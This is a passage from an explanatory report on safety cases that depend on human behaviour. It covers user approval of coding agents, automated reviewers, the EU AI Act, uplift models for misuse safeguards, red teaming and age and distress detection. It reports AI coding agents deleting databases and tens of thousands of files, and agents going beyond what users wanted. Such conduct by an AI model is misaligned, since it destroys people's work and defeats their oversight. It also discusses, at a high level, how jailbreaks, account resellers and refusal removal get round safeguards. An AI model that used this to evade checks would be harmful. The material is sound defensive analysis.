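| 5% (after 50 or more prompts) | 0.5 | 9.5 | About 3,470 |

The company can't work out the catch rate from its approval records. If reviewers reject 300 of 10,000 actions a day, they approve 97%, whether those 300 include nine of the harmful actions or three. Counting the harmful actions discovered later doesn't give the catch rate either, because some will never be discovered.

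The workload alone should make a safety case author suspicious of a high figure. One person working eight hours would have less than three seconds for each action. Spending 10 seconds on each would take nearly 28 hours, so the company would need four reviewers.

To measure the catch rate, the company can plant harmful requests among the real ones, as Anthropic did, and make sure that approving them has no effect. A small test that allows no misses would reject many good reviewers, as with the 20-driver test. A larger test that allows some misses is fairer, and catching 280 of 300 planted requests would show, with 95% confidence, a catch rate of at least 90%.

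The planted errors have to be rare, because people look harder for something they see often. At one per 1,000 actions, the company could plant 10 a day, or 300 in a month. That would double the frequency of harmful requests to two in 1,000, which is still far more realistic than Yan's seven in 18. The company should spread the planted errors over many reviewers and long sessions. As in the driving trials, each person's first planted error is the most informative.

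The errors used to test reviewers also have to resemble the ones the agent really makes. Catching an obvious command to erase a disk takes only attention, but catching a plausible command with the wrong folder name requires understanding the command. If nine of ten harmful actions overwrite scratch files and the tenth deletes a customer database, a reviewer could catch 90% and miss the most serious one, so the company should report the catch rate separately for each level of severity. It should also count the harmless actions that reviewers reject, because a reviewer who rejects everything has a perfect catch rate.

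A company can keep planting errors after the test ends. Airport security systems insert fake images of weapons into X-ray scans, which keeps screeners alert and measures their performance. If a company tests its reviewers while such a programme is running, the result holds only while the programme continues.

### Asking fewer and better questions

The most obvious remedy for habitual approval is to ask less often. In its automated mode, Claude Code lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without a check, because the user can review the edits later. Anthropic reserves its automated reviewer for actions such as shell commands and changes outside the project.

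Yan's study suggests that showing users fewer prompts isn't enough. In one design, a model approved eight of the 18 actions and flagged the other 10 for the participant to review, including all seven cases of overreach. Participants blocked 53.9% of those seven, no better than people who had to approve all 18 actions. Automatically blocking every flagged action would have stopped all seven, but also three of the 11 actions that the task required. A safety case author should check whether letting users approve flagged actions adds protection or removes it.

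In the third design, participants set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. They therefore still had to make most decisions during the day, and they approved two-thirds of the overreach they saw.

Better information in the prompt may help more. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends showing whether the user can recover from an action. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected line-by-line code changes were less likely to approve, without checking, four sensitive types of action, including destructive commands. Those developers may have been more careful to begin with, so the system's developer would need to test a new prompt with planted errors to show that it helps users catch more of them.

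An agent can also pause when the user becomes inactive or leaves the page, as OpenAI's 2025 browsing agent, Operator, did on sensitive sites such as email. Like a driver monitor, this can show that the person is present but not that they are following what the agent does. It works best when the agent would otherwise continue without approval. An agent that already waits for approval does nothing while the user is away, and the danger is that they will return and approve the requests without checking them.

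### Containing and undoing errors

Some errors happen too fast for anyone to stop. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized*, reports that a Cursor coding agent wiped a company's database in nine seconds. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes a developer's allegation that Claude Code destroyed his work. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* attributes the loss to the mishandling of a type of link between folders. A user watching might have had time to stop the second agent, but would hardly have had time to stop the first.

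Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Where they could tell whether the user had recovered, the loss was partly or wholly permanent in 40% of cases, and recovery was easy in 31%. People are more likely to report disasters than errors they quickly fixed, so 40% is probably too high for agent errors in general. But the reports do show that a developer can't assume every action is reversible just because the agent works on a computer.

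A sandbox limits the damage an agent can do by restricting what it can reach, and this doesn't depend on anyone paying attention. The agent can still delete files inside the sandbox, however. Zhong and colleagues also found that sandboxes often block legitimate work, and that repeated requests to rerun a command outside the sandbox lead users to switch it off. A safety case that relies on a sandbox should therefore include the share of users who keep it on.

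Their own remedy is a file system that holds the agent's changes separately until the user accepts them. They tested it on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. The agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight, and in the other three the original files stayed intact until the user decided whether to accept the changes. On 112 routine tasks, the agent succeeded as often as before while interrupting the user less.

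This replaces many small approvals with one larger review at the end. The user has more time and can see what changed, but may have a lot to read. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 55% of developers found large changes, or changes across several files, difficult to review. Keeping the old version for a month after the user accepts the changes would make the safety case depend less on that review. No file system can undo a leaked password or a sent email, so those actions need a check beforehand.

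### Letting a model do the checking

In August 2026, Anthropic made automated review the default in Claude Code for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans. The reviewer blocks actions it classifies as dangerous, and the agent then looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

The evidence for automated review is better than the evidence for habitual clicking, but the results depend on the test. In addition to the planted-command study, with its 89% result, Anthropic tested an earlier version of the reviewer on 52 real cases in which its agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted. The reviewer missed 17%, though with so few cases the true figure could be from about 8% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user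 had consented. The reviewer blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions, which would be about 40 a day in the 10,000-action example.

Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

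Adding a person after the automated reviewer may not help much. In the planted-command study, the automated reviewer missed 116 commands, and the human testers caught six of them (about 5%). If the two failures had been independent, the testers would have caught about 16. As with the driver and the driver monitor, a safety case can't multiply the two miss rates without showing that the failures are independent.

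Automated review doesn't remove every assumption about users. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Someone who switches to manual approval for one important change is probably more alert than someone facing their fiftieth approval prompt. But a developer that relies on this advice needs to find out how many users follow it and what problems they catch.

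### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, including those used for hiring and for deciding who receives public benefits. A general coding agent isn't high-risk merely because it can run commands.

Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Oversight must aim to reduce risks both in intended use and under reasonably foreseeable misuse. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the provider must enable the people in charge to:

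- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely

The provider can build the oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the organisation that uses it, or do both.

Article 14 doesn't specify what share of errors people must catch, and awareness of automation bias is a weak protection. The doctors in Pakistan had 20 hours of training and still followed bad advice. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the awareness duty will be hard to enforce and that the Act, by focusing on providers, doesn't adequately address how design and context cause the bias. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) adds that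 traditional compliance tests can't easily assess whether oversight is effective.

The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law allows exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. If each person catches 30% of false matches independently, together they catch 51%. But two people looking at the same convincing photograph are likely to make the same mistake, so the real improvement may be smaller.

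None of these duties applies yet, because a July 2026 amendment postponed their start from 2 August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the new schedule covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which include Article 14. According to CADE's *AI Omnibus enters into force across the European Union*, the requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys. The provider of a hiring tool therefore has about a year to measure how many errors its customers' recruiters catch, by planting errors in their ordinary work.

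## AI safety arguments that depend on people keeping to permitted uses

ISO 21448 leaves out users who break the rules on purpose, but an AI safety case has to cover them. The developer has to argue that safeguards make misuse so slow or difficult that few people will succeed. This argument still depends on an assumption about how much effort users will make before giving up.

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through such an argument from start to finish for a hypothetical developer. The developer's AI assistant could give real help with some large-scale harm if it answered every request, so the developer can't argue that the assistant is unable to help.

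### The example safety case

The top claim is that the assistant, with its safeguards, does not add more than a set amount of expected harm, measured for example in deaths or financial damage per year. Three claims support it:

- The assistant can add that much risk only by helping novices along one particular route to harm.
- While the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its own procedures, the risk from that route stays below the threshold.
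- The developer will keep the safeguards in place and effective.

A novice is someone with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt means more than two weeks of work towards the harm.

The developer trains the assistant to refuse harmful requests and runs classifiers that screen both requests and answers. It suspends and then bans users who keep making suspicious requests, and reports the worst cases to the police. Identity checks make it hard to open a new account after a ban. The developer pays people who report jailbreaks, and updates its models every 24 hours to block known jailbreaks.

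To test the safeguards, experts write a set of harmful requests that represents the whole route to causing harm. A red team of people paid to evade the safeguards then tries to get useful answers to these requests. Each answer gets a score from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the assistant would be without safeguards. A curve for each tester shows how many requests the assistant had fulfilled after a given number of hours.

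When testers would have been banned, the developer tells them and adds time to their total instead of closing their accounts, because repeated bans would leave them little time to look for weaknesses. To estimate that added time, a different team measures how long it takes to get round the identity checks, and experts adjust the figure for illegal methods the team can't use.

### Turning effort into added risk

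To estimate how much harm the safeguards prevent, which hours of effort alone don't show, Clymer and colleagues use an "uplift model". Experts estimate the number of attempts per year (*a*), the average damage from a successful one (*D*), and the chance of success after time *t* without the assistant, *p*_none(*t*). They also estimate the distribution of how long would-be attackers will persist, called "willingness to pay" although it measures time, not money.

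Tests of the model's abilities provide *p*_pre(*t*), the chance of success with an assistant that has no safeguards. Safeguards then stretch the timetable. If work that used to take time *t* now needs an extra time *e* for evasion, then

*p*_post(*t* + *e*) = *p*_pre(*t*)

and the added risk is

*a* × *D* × (average of *p*_post − average of *p*_none),

where both averages are taken over how long people persist. (The paper's printed equation for risk without the assistant contains *p*_pre, but its definitions call for *p*_none.)

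The figures below are invented. There are 100 attempts a year, each successful attempt causes $10 million of damage, and each month of work with the assistant requires two more months of evading safeguards.

| How long the person persists | Attempts per year | Chance of success, no assistant | Assistant without safeguards | Assistant with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60 | 0% | 1% | 0% |
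| 3 months | 30 | 0.5% | 5% | 1% |
| 12 months | 10 | 4% | 20% | 7% |
| **Expected successes per year** | | **0.55** | **4.1** | **1.0** |

With safeguards, a person who persists for three months gets only one month's work done, so their chance of success falls from 5% to 1%. A person who persists for a year gets four months' work done, which gives them a 7% chance in this example. Someone who gives up after a month gets about ten days' work done and does not succeed.

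Without safeguards, the assistant adds 3.55 successes a year, or $35.5 million of damage. Safeguards reduce this to 0.45 successes, or $4.5 million. If the threshold is $5 million, the developer can release the assistant with safeguards.

Two-thirds of the remaining added risk comes from the ten people who persist for a year. The safeguards stop everyone who gives up after a month, but the result depends mainly on the most determined users, and the experts probably know least about them. Modest changes to the assumptions about people raise the total above the threshold.

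| Change | Added successes per year | Added damage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | $4.5 million |
| 20 people persist for a year instead of 10, and 50 for a month instead of 60 | 0.75 | $7.5 million |
| A shared jailbreak halves the evasion time | 1.15 | $11.5 million |
| The assistant's release doubles the number of attempts | 1.45 | $14.5 million |

The third row assumes a 2% chance of success after six weeks' work and 11% after six months'. The published model can't represent the change in the last row, because it uses the same number of attempts with and without the assistant and so leaves out people who try only because the assistant exists.

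Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. They concede that some of its assumptions are false but argue that a developer can make all of them cautious. They also say the approach is hard to justify where a few requests could cause serious harm.

### Whether only novices matter

The claim that the assistant adds serious risk only by helping novices is based on experts' interpretation of capability tests. A developer could check this claim by giving the assistant to novices and to people with some training, then comparing how much it helps each group.

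*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory trial with novices. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that model the steps of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety classifiers switched off. The trial therefore compared something close to *p*_none with something close to *p*_pre.

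| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 76 | 77 |
| Completed the core sequence | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. So few people finished that the results were consistent with AI cutting the completion rate to a quarter of the rate without it, or raising it to 2.6 times that rate. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also got further through the procedures at 21 of 22 steps.

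This is reassuring about novices who used the models of mid-2025, but a safety case can't safely treat it as an upper limit. Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst case. Models have since improved a great deal, and users have had more practice with them. METR (2026) concludes that in-depth studies like this one often don't fit commercial release cycles. The results came out six months after the last session, so a developer that waited for such a trial would hold back each model for longer than many models stay current.

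The trial also tested the experts whose judgment the uplift model relies on. Specialists and skilled forecasters had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core sequence, and their figure for the AI group was about five times too high. That error overstated the risk, but participants did better at growing cells than expected, so experts can be wrong in either direction.

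Novices gained far more from AI on tasks they could do at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts without AI on three of the four tests that had an expert comparison. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists similarly mixed results from other studies, ranging from no evidence of any benefit in a laboratory trial with eight people to a 2.53-fold gain with Claude Opus 4. A developer that cites one of these studies should show that the study's tasks match the route to harm in the safety case. The laboratory trial provides little reassurance about cyberattacks, for example, because all the work happens on a computer.

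Hong and colleagues suggest that experts may gain more than novices because they can spot wrong answers and ask better questions, and none of the evidence above shows that trained people gain less. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using one AI attack tool. A cyber safety case that considered only novices would leave out skilled attackers, who are some of the most dangerous users.

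### Whether the red team is good enough

Clymer and colleagues require red-team members to be more capable, on average, than individual novices, and to have at least as many resources and a strong incentive to succeed. They recommend paying bonuses for successful evasion, dropping testers who do much worse than the others, and excluding anyone with shares in the company.

Even an excellent red team can miss a jailbreak that the public later finds. If 50 testers each have a 1% chance of finding a jailbreak that works on every request, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 39%. If 100,000 members of the public each have a 0.01% chance, at least one is almost certain to succeed, even though each tester was 100 times as likely to succeed as each member of the public. The successful user can then share the method with people who could never have found it.

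For this reason, the developer in the example keeps testing after release, and its red team may search the internet and black markets for other people's jailbreaks. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a statement of Google DeepMind's methods, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) suggest giving testers an advantage, such as full knowledge of the safeguards or a weakened version to attack. The best check on the assumption is to record how long outsiders take to find a jailbreak after release and compare that time with the red team's prediction.

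Early signs are not encouraging. In the computer-based study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting information with potentially dangerous uses, despite the models' safeguards. This figure is self-reported, much of the information may have been harmless in context, and the models dated from 2025. But the participants were novices, not specialists in evasion, so a developer whose red team predicted that getting past the safeguards would take weeks of effort would need to explain the difference.

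### Whether the test requests are representative

If attackers ask for things that the test set doesn't cover, the measured evasion time may be irrelevant. In the example, only expert judgment supports the claim that the requests are representative. A developer could test this claim by having a second group of experts write a new set without seeing the original, and checking whether the safeguards do equally well on both. It could also compare the test set with requests that its classifiers flag after release, although the flagged requests won't include any that the classifiers miss.

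Trials with novices provide another check because they record what people ask. Hong and colleagues found that participants with AI sent an average of 23 prompts a day and that 60% of them uploaded images for the models to analyse. A test set of only written questions would not have covered the image uploads.

The number of prompts matters too. In the example safety case, experts judge that a novice won't benefit from more than three fulfilled requests a day, and the developer designs its test of daily updates around that figure. Many of the 23 prompts were probably follow-up questions or harmless, so that count isn't directly comparable to three fulfilled requests. But if a novice could benefit from ten fulfilled requests a day, a jailbreak that worked for one day before an update would provide more than three times as much help as the safety case assumes.

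Shah and colleagues note that attackers can also split a harmful task into questions that each look innocent. Clymer and colleagues let their red team reword or divide requests for the same reason. The problem is worse in fields with many routes to harm. According to Martin, the tools behind recent AI-assisted cyberattacks were designed for authorised security testing, so the requests they send to a model may closely resemble a legitimate customer's.

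### Whether attackers give up

The willingness-to-pay distribution is the hardest input to check, because nobody can run a trial with real attackers. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 128 of 153 people completed at least 35 sessions, but the researchers paid them by the hour. Better evidence might come from past criminal cases, from how often banned users return, or from the prices of jailbreaks and stolen accounts.

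Recent cyberattacks suggest that time alone is the wrong measure of attackers' effort. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a "marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* describes attackers using AI agents that search exhaustively, learn immediately from failures and cost little to run. A person who would give up after a weekend can leave an agent working for a month, so for such attacks the developer should estimate how much money people will spend, as well as how many hours.

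The NCSC attributed the lower costs largely to attack tools combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell access to a model without the developer's permission. Their customers don't need to pass an identity check or worry much about a ban, because the account belongs to someone else. Any estimate of the cost of evasion in the safety case has to include this option. Other attackers continue by moving to an open model with fewer safeguards.

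These reports don't show how many attackers got past a developer's safeguards, or how many would have attacked without AI. The NCSC said that the tools gave typical attackers no new capability, that they were easy to detect, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Three weeks earlier, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) had reported that experts saw a surge in newly discovered software flaws but no matching rise in their exploitation. Still, the uplift model would miss a rise in attacks that use known methods if it held the number of attempts fixed.

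### Google DeepMind's two routes

Shah and colleagues describe two kinds of safety case for misuse, the inability case and the mitigation case. Once a model can provide dangerous help, a mitigation case has to replace the inability case.

| | Inability | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Main evidence | The model fails tests that stand in for dangerous tasks | A red team can't easily get past the safeguards |
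| Assumption about users | Nobody will get much more out of the model than the testers did | Few people will make the effort needed, or share a method with those who won't |
| What would defeat it | A better way of using the model | A jailbreak, stolen weights or a way round account bans |

Inability cases need fewer assumptions about users, but they do assume that users won't get more out of the model than the developer's tests did. Shah and colleagues point to a cybersecurity benchmark on which other researchers improved a model's performance by up to 20 times, using tools, step-by-step reasoning and other techniques. A developer that had tested the model without these techniques would have wrongly concluded that it was harmless. The developer therefore has to put in about as much effort as a motivated attacker would, and test a version of the model without refusals.

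For a mitigation case, Shah and colleagues recommend that the red team pick a key assumption from the safety case, such as "our classifiers detect requests about this stage of the work", and look for examples that break it. The developer has to resolve any such examples, which are called defeaters. This is more useful than a general search for jailbreaks because each result is evidence about a particular claim.

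Shah and colleagues write that red teaming can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous ability, but they admit that relating this to overall risk needs more research. The uplift model is one attempt to make that connection. Google DeepMind's published policy doesn't require anything so explicit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that the company gave more detail than other developers about what goes into a safety case, but gave no numerical confidence level or safety margin. In the April 2026 version, the company still judges whether the remaining risk is "acceptable" and says that its assessments will often be partly subjective.

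That version also lets Google consider what other public models can do. If a rival's model is equally capable and has few safeguards, releasing another one probably adds little risk. The uplift model gives the same result because a rival's model raises *p*_none. This reasoning is sound for a single release, but it lets every developer justify weak safeguards by pointing to the others. A safety case that uses this reasoning should also report total risk, so that readers can see whether the added risk is low only because the existing risk is already high.

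### When anyone can download the model

Most of the safeguards in the example work only while the model runs on the developer's computers. When a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), anyone can run a copy on their own machines. The developer can't see the requests, ban the user or update the copy. Users can leave out the classifiers and, as Shah and colleagues note, easily remove refusals with further training.

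In the uplift model, evasion then takes only a small, one-time effort, which somebody else may already have made by publishing a version without refusals. The chance of success is close to *p*_pre for everyone. In the numerical example, added damage would rise from $4.5 million to almost $35.5 million.

The developer could instead try to keep the dangerous ability out of the model. The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights it released on 4 November 2026. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous Kimi model had scored 33%.

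Moonshot's filtering raised the model's failure rate on the test from 9.5% to 19%. But the model kept more than four-fifths of its improvement over its predecessor, so the result can't support an inability case. The model probably kept so much because hacking draws on general programming skill, which the company didn't want to remove. Filtering may work better for knowledge that has few other uses.

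Someone could also teach the model what the developer left out. Shah and colleagues set a demanding standard for removal: restoring the ability should take about as many resources as creating it in a model that never had it. They report that researchers dispute whether any current method truly deletes knowledge from a trained model. A developer that relies on filtering should therefore try to restore the ability through further training, and report how much data and computing power that took.

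Google's policy also allows the argument that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. This may be a good reason to publish a model, but it isn't evidence that users will behave well or that the model is safe. The developer should state it separately so that decision-makers know what risks they are accepting.

### Users who mean no harm

The uplift model doesn't fit a 12-year-old who lies about their age or someone who tells a chatbot that they want to die. Making the chatbot harder to use might drive these users away, but refusing outright could leave a person in crisis without help. The developer needs evidence that the assistant responds well to such users, not that they will stay away.

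Much of this conduct probably isn't misuse. A child who enters a false birth date has broken the terms of service. A lonely adult who talks to a general-purpose assistant for five hours a day probably hasn't, since the developer offers conversation and sets few limits on it. Developers can easily foresee both kinds of use, so a safety case has to cover them even if the terms forbid them.

*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, October 2025) estimates how often such conversations occur. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time.

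| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of users in a given week | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

The safety case concerns the 0.15% of users who show explicit signs of suicidal intent in a given week, even though the other 99.85% show none. If the assistant responded badly to one in a hundred of these 1.2 million people, that would be 12,000 people a week. A trial with 1,000 randomly chosen users would include only one or two of them, so the developer has to test these conversations separately.

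The rates don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress, since many people were in crisis before they opened it. OpenAI also cautioned that such conversations are hard to detect and that small changes in method could alter the figures considerably.

### What distress detection and age checks achieve

OpenAI tested its models on more than 1,000 conversations about suicide and self-harm. An updated version of GPT-5 met the company's standards in 91% of cases, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were difficult, so the failure rate in ordinary use should be lower than 9%. The test shows that training can improve responses, but it did not measure whether users came to less harm.

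OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable as conversations grew longer, and several lawsuits against chatbot makers concern exchanges that lasted for months. A safety case that relies on tests of single messages would not account for this loss of reliability.

Detecting distress is also difficult because it is rare. A detector that flags 90% of the 1.2 million users with signs of suicidal intent would find 1.08 million of them and miss 120,000. If it also wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it would flag about 8 million other people, and only about one alert in eight would be correct. Showing a helpline number to all 9 million people flagged would do little harm, but sending police to their homes would do a great deal. A developer that wants to take stronger action therefore needs a much more accurate detector or a person to review each case.

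Age checks have a similar trade-off. Asking for a birth date stops only children who answer honestly. Software that estimates age from a photograph does better but isn't precise. NIST, the US standards agency, found in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (2024) that the average error on a set of visa photographs had fallen from 4.3 years to 3.1 over a decade.

If errors of that size follow a normal distribution with no bias, about 40% of 17-year-olds would appear to be 18 or over. Requiring an estimated age of 25 would cut this to about 2%, but half of 25-year-olds would then have to prove their age in another way. A check that reliably keeps out younger children may therefore do little to keep out older teenagers. The developer should report the error rate for each year of age, including children who borrow an adult's face or account.

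OpenAI announced in September 2025 that it would estimate users' ages from how they use ChatGPT, and give anyone it was unsure about the version for under-18s. This default sensibly reduces dependence on the age check, because giving a child the adult version may cause harm, which is worse than inconveniencing an adult. The safety case still needs evidence that the under-18 version is safe for teenagers, because even a perfect age check would only send more of them to it.

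There is less evidence on people who come to depend on a chatbot. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) followed 981 people for four weeks. Those who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. The researchers assigned the type of chatbot and conversation at random, but participants chose how long to spend, so loneliness may have led to heavy use instead of the reverse. A developer could learn more by randomly giving some heavy users break reminders or a less intimate style of reply, then asking all the heavy users several months later how they were.

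## Accepting the remaining risk and checking it after release

Whatever safeguards a developer adds, some drivers will look away at the wrong moment, and some users will get past an AI model's refusals. The developer has to decide whether the remaining risk is low enough for release. After release, it has to check whether that decision was right, because people may behave differently once they have used the product for a few months.

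### What counts as tolerable

ISO 21448 requires makers to remove unreasonable risk, not all risk. ISO defines unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable in its context "according to valid societal moral concepts". That definition contains no number, so the maker has to choose an acceptance criterion, the level or test that the remaining risk must meet. The criterion can be a rate based on traffic statistics, such as one accident per so many kilometres, or a comparison, such as a steering error whose effect is no worse than that of a gust of wind.

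The maker also needs validation targets, the test results that would support a claim that it has met the criterion. ISO's example is an endurance run of a set number of hours without hazardous behaviour. One criterion may need several targets. If the criterion for the lane-keeping system were no more than one serious crash per 100 million miles, the maker might set one target for the system's errors and another for drivers' responses to them.

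Makers and regulators use three main principles to choose a criterion.

| Principle | Question it asks |
|---|---|
| As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP) | Would reducing the risk further cost far more than it is worth? |
| No worse than existing systems | Is the new system at least as safe as the one it replaces? |
| Positive risk balance | Does the system cause less harm overall than human driving? |

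ALARP comes from British safety law. Feakins and colleagues explain that whoever is responsible for a risk may accept it once the cost of reducing it further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. British regulators also treat some risks as intolerable whatever the cost of reducing them. French railways developed the second principle, and Germany's ethics commission on automated driving adopted the third in 2017.

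The same car can pass two of these tests and fail the other. Suppose drivers have 10 serious crashes per billion miles when they steer themselves, nine with last year's lane-keeping system and eight with this year's. The new system is safer than both human driving and its predecessor, but a better driver camera would cut crashes to seven. If each car covers 100,000 miles with the system on, the camera would prevent one serious crash per 10,000 cars. At $50 per car, that is $500,000 per crash prevented, which most regulators would consider good value, so ALARP requires the camera. At $5,000 per car, it would be $50 million per crash prevented, and the maker could reasonably leave the camera out.

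The two comparative principles depend heavily on the baseline. For a Level 2 system, a fair baseline is the same car on the same roads, with emergency braking on and the driver steering. A maker would struggle to show a positive risk balance against that baseline, because Cicchino found no added benefit from partial automation in the Nissans and BMWs she studied.

An overall balance can also hide who bears the risk. A system that saved three of its own drivers for every two stranded motorists it killed would pass an overall test, although the motorists never agreed to the trade. The safety case should therefore separately report the risk to people outside the car.

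### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether the maker knows about them and whether they are hazardous.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | The driver glances at the speedometer on an empty road | The driver is reading a phone when the system loses the lane |
| **Unknown** | A habit the maker hasn't noticed, and that does no harm | A habit the maker hasn't noticed, and that defeats the driver monitor |

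The maker tries to shrink both hazardous areas. It can test known hazards directly and change the design until the risk is acceptable, but it must first discover the unknown ones. Each discovery moves a scenario into the known area. For a maker that had never considered it, a phone held in line with the road was an unknown hazard until the Philadelphia crash.

Nobody can list the unknown hazards that remain, but a maker can estimate how often they cause harm by recording ordinary driving, though it is difficult to record the large amount of driving this requires.

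### How many miles a claim needs

If serious crashes occur independently at a constant rate of *r* per mile, the chance of seeing none in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5% when *n* = ln(20)/*r*, or about 3/*r*. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than one per 100 million miles, the maker needs about 300 million miles without a serious crash, and more miles for each crash that occurs.

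| Serious crashes observed | Miles needed to support one per 100 million |
|---|---|
| 0 | 300 million |
| 1 | 474 million |
| 2 | 630 million |
| 3 | 775 million |

A system that only just met the criterion would have a 5% chance of completing 300 million miles without a crash, and one ten times as safe would have a 74% chance.

A test fleet of 100 cars, each covering 50,000 miles a year, would take 60 years to drive 300 million miles. A million customers who each drove 3,000 miles a year with the system on would take about five weeks. Release therefore produces the evidence quickly, but customers and everyone near them bear the risk in the meantime. If the true rate of serious crashes were ten times the criterion, about 30 would happen in those five weeks.

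Customers' miles are also better evidence about supervision than test miles, because professional test drivers know what to look for and are paid to watch. But a major software update can make the earlier miles much less relevant.

An assumption about drivers can greatly reduce the testing a system needs. If drivers correct 99 of every 100 dangerous errors, the system can make one such error per million miles and still meet the criterion. Supporting that error rate takes only 3 million error-free miles instead of 300 million. But if drivers correct only 90 in 100, there will be a serious crash every 10 million miles, ten times the permitted rate. The 3-million-mile test can't reveal this, because a run without errors gives drivers nothing to correct. The maker would also need to test drivers' responses, and supporting the 99% figure would take 299 drivers, all of whom correct the error they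 are tested on.

Wagner and Carlan (2024), in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*, acknowledge that makers of driverless vehicles rarely have enough crash data before release to demonstrate a positive risk balance. They propose a "positive trust balance" instead, in which the maker argues from its testing, engineering rigour, safety culture and plans for learning from the vehicles' use on the road. They also warn makers not to set low initial standards in the expectation that later updates will fix the bugs. Relying on a positive trust balance is a sensible way to make a decision that can't wait 60 years, but it works only if the maker finds out what happens after release.

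### Indicators that an assumption has failed

ISO added clause 13 in the 2022 edition of ISO 21448. The clause covers what the maker should observe after customers start using a function, and how it should evaluate and resolve the problems it finds.

UL 4600, an American safety standard first published in 2020 for autonomous products, ties this monitoring to particular claims in the safety case through safety performance indicators. Each indicator is a measurement with a limit, and crossing the limit signals that a claim may be false. Wagner and Carlan distinguish these indicators from evidence, which the developer generally collects before an assessment to show that a claim is true.

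Lagging indicators measure harm or near-harm, such as deaths, crashes, traffic violations and near misses. Leading indicators measure things that may predict harm, such as how often the sensors fail to recognise an object. Leading indicators usually relate to more detailed claims and give useful results sooner. UL 4600 is about self-driving vehicles, but the method also suits assumptions about users. The two indicators below are examples with illustrative figures.

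| | Drivers of a lane-keeping system | Users of a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption | When the car drifts, at least 19 in 20 drivers steer back within two seconds | Users reject at least nine in ten destructive commands that the agent asks them to approve |
| Measurement | Share of recorded drifts in which the driver didn't steer in time | Share of planted, harmless copies of such commands that users approved |
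| Monthly sample | 1,000 drifts | 300 planted commands |
| Limit | 65 failures | 40 approvals |
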